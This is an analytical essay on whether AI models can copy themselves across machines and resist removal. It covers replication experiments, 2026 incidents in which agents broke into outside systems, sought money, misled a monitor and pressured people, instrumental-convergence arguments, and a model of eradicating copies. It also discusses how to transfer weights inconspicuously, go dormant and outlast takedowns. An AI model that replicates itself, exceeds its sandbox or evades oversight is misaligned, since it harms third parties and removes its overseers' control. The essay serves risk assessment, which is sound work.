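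This is the most complete demonstration so far of a model copying *itself* from machine to machine. But the researchers had equipped every server with a suitable GPU and planted the weaknesses. They had also made the same name lead to the next target each time, so the agent never had to search for one.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built in June 2026 comes closer to a self-sustaining population because it ran its model on the machines it captured. It used no AI company's service, so no provider could have stopped it by refusing a request or closing an account. The test network was more varied than Palisade's websites. It included Linux, Windows and household devices, and had weaknesses common in corporate networks. But the researchers built the network and chose the worm's purpose.

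### Copying onto household devices

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a replicator could manage without data-centre GPUs. They published the study on 12 October 2026 for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what models could do if misused or out of control. They targeted internet-of-things devices, which are everyday appliances with a network connection, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Many of these have poor security, and few owners would notice an unwanted program on one.

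The study divides replication into five steps, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The model finds a target, gains the ability to run code on it, transfers the weights and supporting software, starts inference, and repeats the process from the new device. Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this sequence in separate experiments, with different models on different hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't publicly shown a replicator spreading by itself between real consumer devices.

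The experiment with the 15 TV boxes tested only whether they could run a model, not whether it could spread. No single box could hold the model, Google's Gemma 4, which takes up about 13 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, because each box had only one to four gigabytes of memory. A copy that needs all 15 boxes has to take over roughly 15 more before it can reproduce, and unless it has spares, it may stop whenever somebody unplugs one.

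In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model, the nine-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, could work out how to run on unfamiliar hardware. It got inference running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. This is probably the study's most novel result, since programmers have to prepare conventional malware for each kind of device in advance. The model also did better when it could read notes from earlier attempts, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. This is relevant to how a population of replicating models might evolve.

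Replication on such hardware would be slow. Centrum.cz reports that preparing inference alone took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. If the larger model is Gemma running at the TV boxes' 0.39 tokens a second, 71 hours allows only about 100,000 tokens, so much of the delay would be the time the model needs to write its commands and reasoning. Zhou and Freeman expect a population like this to take days to double. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), it could keep growing at that pace as long as the compromised devices infect enough others.

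Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that only one open-weight model in the study, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, completed the full cycle. It reached all eight test nodes in four of five trials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan post that is hostile to Anthropic but quotes the study's caveats. The test devices were programs that imitate an Android device, and their entry point required no password. Anthropic calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

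No TV box could hold GLM-5.2 either. Zhou and Freeman gave it a server of its own, and from there it put a much smaller Llama model onto every device it reached. As in Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, the model that could do the job wasn't the one it left behind. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, unless the Llama models could have carried on alone, and nothing in the results suggests that they could. This setup therefore differs from the replicator Anthropic warns about, which would run on household devices and be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off.

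Even a very large population of this kind would have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman based their estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews. Centrum.cz reports their estimate that a fleet of similar size could run about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined power of at most about 40 H100 GPUs. More than 3,000 copies would therefore share the equivalent of one GPU. Dwarkesh Patel's figures imply a spot price of a little under $2 an hour per GPU, so anyone could rent 40 of them for about $75 an hour. A botnet is poorly suited to running AI models, though it has other uses, such as flooding websites with traffic.

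In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested that within a year or less AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The Korea Times treats the October study as the first attempt to explain how that might happen, but adds that the study's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. The replication they describe is much slower and weaker than what Amodei had in mind. Zhou and Freeman call one form it could take a "digital slime mold". They also mention a model that breaches data centres at high speed, which they did not test.

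### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. They project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, these models will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. As of mid-October 2026, the projection has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

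Headlines such as Hindustan Times' *Claude maker Anthropic warns AI models can replicate themselves by 2026 end* overstate the projection, which concerns a score on a simplified test with emulated devices and an open entry point. A small model could reach that score without ever infecting a real TV box. Even after infecting one, it would have to run on the weak devices it captured and do the next round of work from there, at a fraction of a token per second.

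The timing is plausible because small gains in reliability at each step compound into a large gain over the whole sequence. If a model gets each of the five steps right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the cycle 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 77 per cent of the time. An unreliable model can therefore become a fairly dependable replicator within one or two releases, and the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test seems to fit this pattern.

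Palisade also tested small models. The older Qwen model with 35 billion weights produced no copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size produced 4 in 31. With so few copies, chance could explain that difference, but it is unlikely to explain why the successor gained full control of the target in 81 per cent of runs, up from 36 per cent. The 27-billion-weight model, which falls within Anthropic's definition of small, had already copied itself from server to server in May, using GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory and software that models are good at using. Small models can therefore already replicate on good hardware when the targets are easy to break into. Zhou and Freeman's projection concerns whether they can do so on bad hardware.

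Freedom Bunker also questions Anthropic's motive. Anthropic sells closed models, and the only model that completed the cycle is Chinese and open-weight. The post argues that the study builds a case for restricting open-weight releases. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. The company has a commercial interest that may have influenced which results the study emphasized. That interest is less likely to have produced the results themselves, since Palisade found comparable abilities in Alibaba's open-weight models five months earlier.

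### The objections of security specialists

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, criticized Palisade's study in comments to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He called the test environments "soft jelly" and pointed out that the researchers had planted the weaknesses for the models to find. He thought the outcome might look far less scary in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

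He is right about the corporate case, and Air and colleagues describe their targets in much the same terms. No one tried to stop the agent in any of the full replication runs. RepliBench came closest to testing this in the part that simulated realistic defences around a model's weights, where the models struggled.

The same objection would be weaker against the Anthropic study, although an entry point without a password sounds even more artificial than a planted flaw. According to Centrum.cz, some cheap Android boxes leave the factory with such an entry point open, and Kimwolf's operators exploited devices of this kind. Branded devices with standard Android have several layers of protection. The entry point in Anthropic's test was therefore unrealistic for most household electronics but quite realistic for the cheapest boxes, of which there are millions.

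O'Reilly shared other specialists' view that large transfers would expose a replicator, and compared sending 100 gigabytes after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. This argument is good for large models on company networks but mostly fails for small models on home computers. At half a byte per weight, a model with nine billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading 20 megabits a second can send in half an hour, and few households watch their traffic. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. A download from a popular public site is presumably less conspicuous than a huge transfer between two servers. However, the models small enough to transfer inconspicuously can't yet complete the replication cycle on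 household hardware.

O'Reilly's last objection was that the result wasn't very new. He accepted that this was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server, but malware has been copying itself between computers for decades. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the result was more "a worm with a planner attached" than anything grander.

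That description is accurate but not reassuring, because worms without a planner have already done serious damage. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, tried default passwords on household devices and could use only the methods its creators had prepared. A planner that can work out eight out of nine kinds of hardware removes some of that limit. But Kimwolf reached 1.8 million devices without carrying an AI model. A criminal who wants a botnet today can have a faster one by leaving the weights out, so a planner is useful only where ordinary methods fail or where no criminal is around to update them. The second case is the relevant one for a population of models without an owner.

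### How strong the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to people losing control of AI, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. For each study, three raters judged whether it measured the property, whether it covered the property's full scope and whether the findings would carry over to the real world. They rated autonomous replication "Speculative", below six of the other properties, which they rated "weakly plausible". Only two of the studies covered autonomous replication, one giving weak evidence for the ability and the other weak evidence against it.

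Conflicting results from that period aren't surprising, because a test that gave the agent a machine and asked for a copy could easily come out positive, while one that asked for every skill a copy would need on the open internet would come out negative. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes all the results that showed the steepest improvements, including those from Opus 4.6, the worm and the household-device study. Its rating therefore reflects the older experiments more than what models can do now.

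Its criticism that the tests are unrealistic still applies to the newer work. Uuk and colleagues found no study with high real-world validity, and they suspect that responsible researchers can never achieve it for the most dangerous abilities. Measuring how well a replicator spreads on the open internet would require releasing one. Failure in an artificial test is also weak evidence, because a model that fails with one scaffolding may succeed with another. Uuk and colleagues also warn that striking positive results attract more attention than null ones and so are more likely to be included in a review.

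There is now good evidence that models can break into weakly defended machines, install a model there and use the captured hardware to continue. They have done each of these steps several times in different laboratories. Nobody has shown a model doing all of them for more than a few hours on machines it found itself, while people tried to remove it. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Setting | What the agent copied | Who set the goal | Result | What was missing |
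| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fudan, 2024, as reported by Live Science | A machine the researchers provided | Itself | Researchers | 50% and 90% for two models | Break-in, income, defenders |
| Fudan, 2025 | A machine the researchers provided | Itself | Researchers, in the standard test | 11 of 32 systems | Break-in, income, defenders |
| RepliBench, AI Security Institute | Separate tasks in test environments | Depends on the task | Researchers | Strong at obtaining computing power, weak at installing copies and staying online | One run from start to finish |
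| Open-weight models, Air and colleagues | Isolated network, plus one chain of rented servers | Itself | Researchers | 0% to 33% | Search for targets, defenders, income |
| Closed models, Air and colleagues | Isolated network | A Qwen model | Researchers | Opus 4.6 81%, GPT-5.4 33% | Access to their own weights, search for targets, defenders |
| Toronto worm, 2026 | Isolated network of mixed devices | The worm and its open-weight model | Researchers | Spread using the GPUs of captured machines | Search for GPUs on the open internet |
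| Nine-billion-weight model, Zhou and Freeman | Nine types of hardware | Nothing; it only set up inference | Researchers | Eight of nine types | Break-in and a complete cycle |
| GLM-5.2, Zhou and Freeman | Eight emulated devices with no password | A small Llama model | Researchers | All eight in four of five trials | Running itself on the devices, real security |

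## Whether models try to spread

The replication experiments show what a model can do when someone asks it to copy itself, and a hobbyist who sets up a self-funding agent would be making that kind of request. A model that escapes from its developer's servers without being asked would need some inclination of its own to copy itself.

That inclination could be a standing aim to survive, which would lead the model to copy itself whatever its job was, even if copying interfered with the job or the job was already done. Or the model might copy itself only because a copy helps with the job, in which case it would have no reason to continue once the job was done. For example, an agent that has to answer customers within a second might start another copy because one is too slow.

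### Why a long task gives a reason to keep running

An agent can't run a website for a year if someone switches it off partway through. Almost any long task, including managing a fund or working on a hard theorem, therefore gives an agent a reason to keep running, and often to acquire money, access and spare copies of itself. This tendency for very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful is called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

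A toy calculation shows how general the argument is. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and any of nine others by staying on. If its preferences among the ten were random, shutdown would rank first only one time in ten. With 999 other outcomes, it would rank first one time in a thousand. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for agents that always choose the best available action.

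However, developers train a model to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, rather than drawing its preferences at random. A model also doesn't always find the best action, and it may never consider copying itself. Copying is risky too, since a developer who discovers an unauthorised copy will probably shut down the original as well, leaving the task unfinished. Similarly, few people rob banks, even though more money would help with almost any plan. Instrumental convergence is a reason to look for self-copying, particularly as tasks get longer and agents get better at planning, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular model will do it.

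### Copying as part of the job

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how inclined models are to copy themselves. They gave agents a job in which copying would help, without mentioning copying. They put each agent on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a common program for running many copies of a service. They tested 21 models, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, and gave each ten trials in each of two settings.

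In the load test, the agent handled user requests and had to bring its workload back to a healthy level whenever it got too high. The prompt told it to "take appropriate measures". Eighteen of the 21 models added at least one copy of themselves in some trial, but this is little evidence about their inclinations because the job required it. A trial counted as complete only if the agent reached at least three copies and the load recovered. Adding copies is also what a human engineer would normally do with an overloaded service. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports the same results with a longer version of the prompt, which told the agent to begin by reading a manual on operating the cluster.

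Zhang and colleagues are right that a success rate on its own is a poor measure of risk. How often an agent made more copies than it needed is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 both succeeded at copying in all ten trials, but Claude added exactly two copies each time, enough to make three, while Qwen overshot every time and added between six and seven on average.

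The paper's headline finding is that over half of the agents showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", meaning that they made too many copies, not just that they attempted replication. Seven of the 21 models made too many copies in at least half of their trials in the load test, and eight did so in the other setting. The share exceeds half, at 14 of 21, only if one counts every model that did so in either setting.

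Some of the excess was plainly confusion. In one run, a small Qwen model scaled the wrong service up to ten copies, which used up the cluster's resources without reducing its own load. A recorded excerpt of the same model's reasoning was about whether its new copies had started and whether the load readings were out of date. These are ordinary questions when troubleshooting a slow server, and nothing in the excerpt concerned the model's own survival.

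What counted as a copy also varied. For an open-weight model running on the cluster, a copy included the weights, but for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-4o, it was only another instance of the agent software, sending requests to the same model on the developer's servers. Those agents could not have escaped this way, however many copies they made, because the developer could have cut them all off at once.

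### Prohibitions and threats

Zhang and colleagues repeated the load test on four models with an added sentence that forbade the agent to "consume or interfere with any cluster resources". They then repeated it with both that sentence and a threat that the agent would be shut down and replaced by another if it failed. The table gives the share of trials in which each model added a copy.

| Model | Original prompt | With the prohibition | With the prohibition and the threat |
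| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights, no reasoning | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns differ only by the threat, so comparing them is the study's cleanest test of a survival motive. The threat made almost no difference. o4-mini's increase from 20 to 30 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues call a "concerning tendency", is one more trial out of ten. Two of the three trials under the threat involved too many copies, compared with none without it, but that is still far too few to separate a motive from chance.

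The results in the prohibition column are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped replicating, but their own figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial. The agent could hardly have followed the prohibition to the letter, because it was already running on the cluster and had been told to fix a problem that more resources would solve. Faced with that conflict, two of the four models put the job first in nearly every trial. Owners who rely on a prompt instruction to limit copying can expect some models to do the same.

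In the second setting, an automated process kept removing copies of the agent's service to free up resources. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an update of the 2025 report, describe the agent's best response as an "escape". The process would also remove any copies added to the existing group, so the agent had to create a separate group that the process wasn't targeting.

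Here the researchers came close to asking for the behaviour. In the prompt, they told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available, warned it that the number of copies might fall, and told it to act if that happened. They counted a separate group of at least three copies as completing the task. They did not tell the agent that the reductions were an order to stop, and a conscientious employee with the same instructions might well have tried the same thing.

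Only seven of the 21 models completed the escape in any trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70 per cent of trials. Most of the others kept adding copies to the group that was being removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most excess copies, 90 over ten trials, but completed the escape in only two. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made excess copies. After creating a new group that worked, it saw that the old group was still shrinking, took this as a sign that it had failed, and created another.

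Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of making too many copies rose from zero in the load test to 70 per cent here, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to a model's core objective can trigger aggressive replication. But the two settings also differ in the task, the solution it required and apparently how the researchers counted excess copies. The large Qwen-2.5 model scored zero for excess copies in the second setting, although in one recorded run it repeatedly asked for nine copies in the original group. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much of the increase the threat caused. The experiment that was able to isolate the threat's effect found almost none.

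The three Shanghai publications are also one body of evidence. The 2025 report covers the load test, the 2026 report covers the termination test, and both give the same results as Zhang and colleagues' paper. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, for other risks, but their replication results are for models from 2024 and 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory placed replication in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards but not for suspending use. It did so mainly because of the Qwen models, and said most of the others were at a manageable level. That seems a fair reading of the load test if the risk in question is agents wasting a company's computing power.

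### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents are better evidence in one respect, because nobody designed them to provoke the behaviour. They involved newer models, real targets and, in the OpenAI case, many agents working together.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents sent unauthorised messages, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. Each of these steps had an obvious use in the cybersecurity tests they were taking, and none involved copying a model's weights. According to Fortune, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

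Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares this to the behaviour of genies in folklore, which grant wishes literally rather than as intended. The comparison fits the evidence well, because a genie can do enormous damage without having a plan of its own.

Some commentators took the lack of a hidden motive as a reason to play down the incident. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*, urges scepticism about the claim that the models had "gone rogue". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the attack the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of agency and intelligence. They are partly answering different questions, since a model can be dangerous even if it is only trying to get a good test score.

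OpenAI says that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks, so the attack was not simple obedience. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The agents were inclined to ignore boundaries for months. Ignoring boundaries is not the same as trying to spread, although a model trying to spread would have to ignore them.

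Hugging Face cut off the agents' access before OpenAI had linked the agents to the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI could still stop the agents because they were running on its own computers, but for days it didn't know it needed to.

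### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's cases allow a closer look at motive because the company published a long analysis of the models' reasoning. In four incidents, Claude models were assigned to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth, from January 2026, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

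The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which, during a test about hidden text, planned to publish a malicious software package that its target would install. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Mythos 5 therefore looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials to buy a number. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the model sought money as a means to an unrelated goal. A self-sustaining population of models would need the same kind of skill. But Mythos 5 sought the money only for this task, and when it found a free email service, it used that instead.

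Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. The package collected credentials and was not a copy of the model. Mythos 5 used one set of credentials to enter a security company's live database. The software repository removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session timed out.

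The other models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, though when Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually carried on.
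- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying, and failing, to abort its task.

The last two incidents are hard to reconcile with a lasting goal of survival, since one model gave up its attack and the other tried to end its own run. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents, and its account of the four incidents describes no model copying its own weights.

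A company has an interest in that conclusion, and a model's stated reasons are not always reliable. In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that claim after examining Mythos 5 more closely. When researchers showed fresh instances of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which classified the environment as simulated and would have missed the attack.

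Anthropic then reran parts of the transcript with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real, but not significantly less likely to proceed. Telling it unambiguously that it was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route every time. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. The model seemed to pay less attention to reasons to stop the longer it had been working on a plan, and an agent copying itself across the internet would be working on its plan for weeks.

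Developers may also be able to reduce momentum. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

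### The UK tests and the manipulation of people

The AI Security Institute's runs are the clearest case of agents targeting people instead of machines. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes the institute as saying that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations". This included trying to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. The Mint article on rogue bots reported that one agent used fake identities to press a human to approve its actions. According to Goncalves De Oliviera, the models were taking the same kind of test as Anthropic's, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text.

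The institute described an attempt to get code into other people's software, not an attempt by either model to move its own weights. According to the technology blog SoftwareSeni, the institute reported the activity to GitHub, which hosts such projects, and GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms. Closing an account removes a false identity, but only the people running the test could stop the agent behind it from opening another.

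In all these cases the agents depended on computing power that a developer or tester supplied, and the most detailed accounts suggest that they were pursuing an assigned task. No model in these incidents is known to have tried to set up a copy of itself outside its developer's control, which is an important step in autonomous replication. The incidents show that some models will break rules, look for money and ignore evidence against their plans when a task seems to require it. If a person gave such a model the task of keeping itself running, it would not need any wish to survive in order to pursue that task.

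The evidence for institutional subversion is limited in a similar way. The agents misused access they had for their work, and at least one tried to manipulate a person whose approval it needed for a single test. But nothing suggests that any of them was trying to gain lasting influence over OpenAI, Anthropic or the institute.

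## Whether a self-sustaining population could be shut down

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. Nobody can do that once copies of a model are running on machines with thousands of different owners. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, expects that people will soon have no way to stop a rogue AI, since its copies could be spread over thousands of machines, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

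A warning like that can mean three different things:

- people cannot eradicate the population, because some copy always survives or somebody starts a new one;
- people cannot keep the population small;
- once such a population exists, humans will inevitably lose control of AI.

A population could survive every attempt at eradication without ever exceeding a few hundred copies, and a very large one could do enormous damage without taking over. One commenter in the 2024 exchange thought replicating AIs might wreck banking and trust in computers, perhaps on the scale of a major solar flare, but doubted that humans would lose control unless robots were also widespread. The AI Security Institute warns that the risks of replication may be "especially difficult to reverse", which could mean that a population would survive eradication attempts, that it would grow very large, or that it would take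 over.

Segerie made all three claims in some form, though he also expected the number of copies to level off. Most of his argument is about eradication, and it supports that claim best.

### A model of copying and removal

Suppose each running copy makes an average of b new copies a day, and hosts, police and device owners remove each copy at an average rate of d a day. The rate b already accounts for the money or stolen hardware a copy needs to multiply.

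If d is at least as large as b, the population is certain to die out eventually. If b is larger, the population will probably grow, but it can still die out through bad luck while it is small. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). After copying there are two lines of descent, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

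q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and when b is larger than d the correct one is d/b. If n copies survive or disappear independently, the chance that they all die out is (d/b)^n.

For example, if b is 0.20 and d is 0.15, a single copy has a 75 per cent chance of leaving no lasting population, but twenty copies have only about a 0.3 per cent chance. Defenders are therefore most likely to succeed while there are few copies, which is also when the copies are hardest to notice.

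If defenders raise d to 0.22, the outbreak ends, although a population of 10,000 copies would take about a year to disappear. To do this, they only need to remove the average copy after four and a half days instead of nearly seven. But anyone who has kept the weights can start again. If people start s fresh copies a day, the population settles at an average of s/(d − b) copies. The table shows what happens for three removal rates, with b fixed at 0.20.

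| Removal rate (d) | Chance that one copy's line dies out | A large population | Average size with one restart a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 75% | Doubles every 14 days | Keeps growing |
| 0.22 | 100% | Halves every 35 days | 50 copies |
| 0.30 | 100% | Halves every 7 days | 10 copies |

A recurring disease is therefore a better comparison than a single outbreak. In a well-vaccinated country, measles outbreaks die out, but travellers keep bringing the virus back. In the model, the population can't be eradicated if the restarts never stop, but it can be kept small unless d stays below b. The model doesn't represent loss of control of AI, which depends on what the copies can do as well as how many there are.

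The model's weakest assumption is that each copy survives or is shut down independently of the others. The copies run the same weights with similar scaffolding, so a method for finding one may work on nearly all of them. If defenders had even a 5 per cent chance of discovering such a method early on, twenty copies would have at least a 5 per cent chance of dying out, far more than 0.3 per cent. Wijk imagined copies avoiding this by working in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, as insurgent groups and hacker networks do.

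The two rates also won't stay constant. As the population grows, d should rise because more copies do more work, spend more money and attract more attention, and b should fall because the easy targets run out. The population would then level off at the size where the two rates are equal, which could be anywhere from a few dozen copies to several million.

### Segerie's reasons for thinking eradication impossible

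Segerie argued that the models' weights would be stored in too many places to delete, that copies could lie dormant, that there would be no central off switch, and that shutting down the internet would cost too much.

The weights would be hard to eliminate, at least for open-weight models. People share them through public sites and directly between home computers, and a 13-gigabyte file fits on a cheap memory stick. But stored files only allow the population to restart and don't make the running population larger. Defenders also keep fixing the flaws covered by the stored model's training data, although the model could read about newer ones once it was running.

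Dormancy would help a few copies survive a single sweep, but it would slow the population's growth. As Segerie pointed out, rebooting every cloud provider wouldn't affect a copy hibernating on somebody's laptop. However, that copy can't reproduce while dormant, and it needs an ordinary program to wake it up, which antivirus software may recognise. If every copy were dormant half the time, b would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Hiding would then have to cut the removal rate from 0.15 to 0.10 just to stop the population from shrinking.

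Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, as saying of an AI spread across many devices that "there may be no single place to shut it down". Some conventional botnets have already had no central point of control. The machines in GameOver Zeus passed instructions to one another, and in 2014 the FBI and its partners disrupted the botnet by feeding the machines false addresses for their peers. That method wouldn't work against copies of an AI that never communicate, but those copies also couldn't coordinate or share what they had learned.

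Segerie's last reason was that the world's logistics depend on the internet, so stopping it for long would starve the cities. That is a strong argument against stopping the internet, but it doesn't show that a population is unstoppable unless milder measures would also fail.

### What happened to earlier botnets

Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems", and defenders do have long experience fighting software that copies itself. They have usually made botnets harmless but have rarely removed every trace of them.

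Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected computer checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions. Security companies and internet registries registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, the defenders blocked most of those too, and the creators eventually abandoned the botnet. Six years later, Hadi Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference, and the infections were disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers.

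Emotet, a criminal botnet that spread by email, came back after a takedown. Police forces from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021, and that April German police used the botnet's own update system to remove it from victims' machines. By November a new version was spreading with help from another botnet.

Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published its source code, so others could build their own versions. Kumari, in *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks*, quotes Jaydeep Singh of the security company Kaspersky as saying that Mirai variants still make up most of the threats the company sees against household devices, ten years after Mirai appeared. Arresting a botnet's creators doesn't retract its published source code, and arrests would not retract the published weights of a self-replicating AI model either.

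Mirai also provides some of the best figures on removal. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, Anthropic's researchers cite a result in which internet providers quarantined infected homes and cleared 92 per cent of infections within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers. The 92 per cent figure comes from a study in which Orçun Çetin and colleagues followed 220 customers, most of them at a single medium-sized provider. They also found that email warnings alone had no observable effect. The Russian news report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) gives the mistaken impression that defenders cleaned up 92 per cent of the whole botnet.

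If infections disappear at a constant rate, removing 74 per cent in 14 days implies a removal rate, d, of about 0.10 a day, and removing 92 per cent, as with quarantine, implies about 0.18. If a replicator on household devices doubled every seven days at the lower removal rate, its replication rate, b, would be about 0.20 a day. Quarantine by every provider would then slow the doubling to about 47 days, and securing a tenth of the vulnerable devices as well would make the population shrink. If the replicator instead doubled every three days at the lower removal rate, quarantine would slow the doubling only to just under five days.

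These estimates probably overstate how well defenders would do, because Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory and a reboot erased it. A model that saved itself to permanent storage would last longer. Providers in many countries may also not quarantine infected devices. Britain now bans default passwords on new devices, which should reduce b, but insecure devices that people already own will stay connected for years.

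Botnet operators can respond quickly to takedowns, as Kimwolf's did in December 2025. According to the Chinese security company XLab, somebody took down the botnet's control addresses at least three times that month. The operators then switched to a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, whose records an ordinary internet registry cannot delete.

Defenders already face an adapting opponent in the people who run a botnet. Conficker's creators gave up, and a million infected machines did very little with nobody to direct them. Copies of a capable model wouldn't need human direction, and would keep adapting even after every human involved was in prison. They might also refuse an uninstall command like the one German police sent to Emotet. Their ability to persist without people is a better reason for concern than their cleverness, since criminals are clever too, but it doesn't show that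 the population would be large.

### Who owns the hardware

A few large technology companies probably own more than half of the world's AI computing power, although nobody publishes a complete count. How much that helps defenders depends on the size of the replicating model.

A very large model can hardly run anywhere outside a data centre. In the 2024 exchange, one participant guessed that the weights of a future frontier model might take up five terabytes even after compression. Holding them would require about eight servers with eight H100s each, which would cost around $120 an hour at the spot price Patel used. A copy would have to find that much hardware in one place and keep paying for it without making the host suspicious. If the main cloud companies checked who was renting large groups of processors, most of the supply would be out of the copy's reach.

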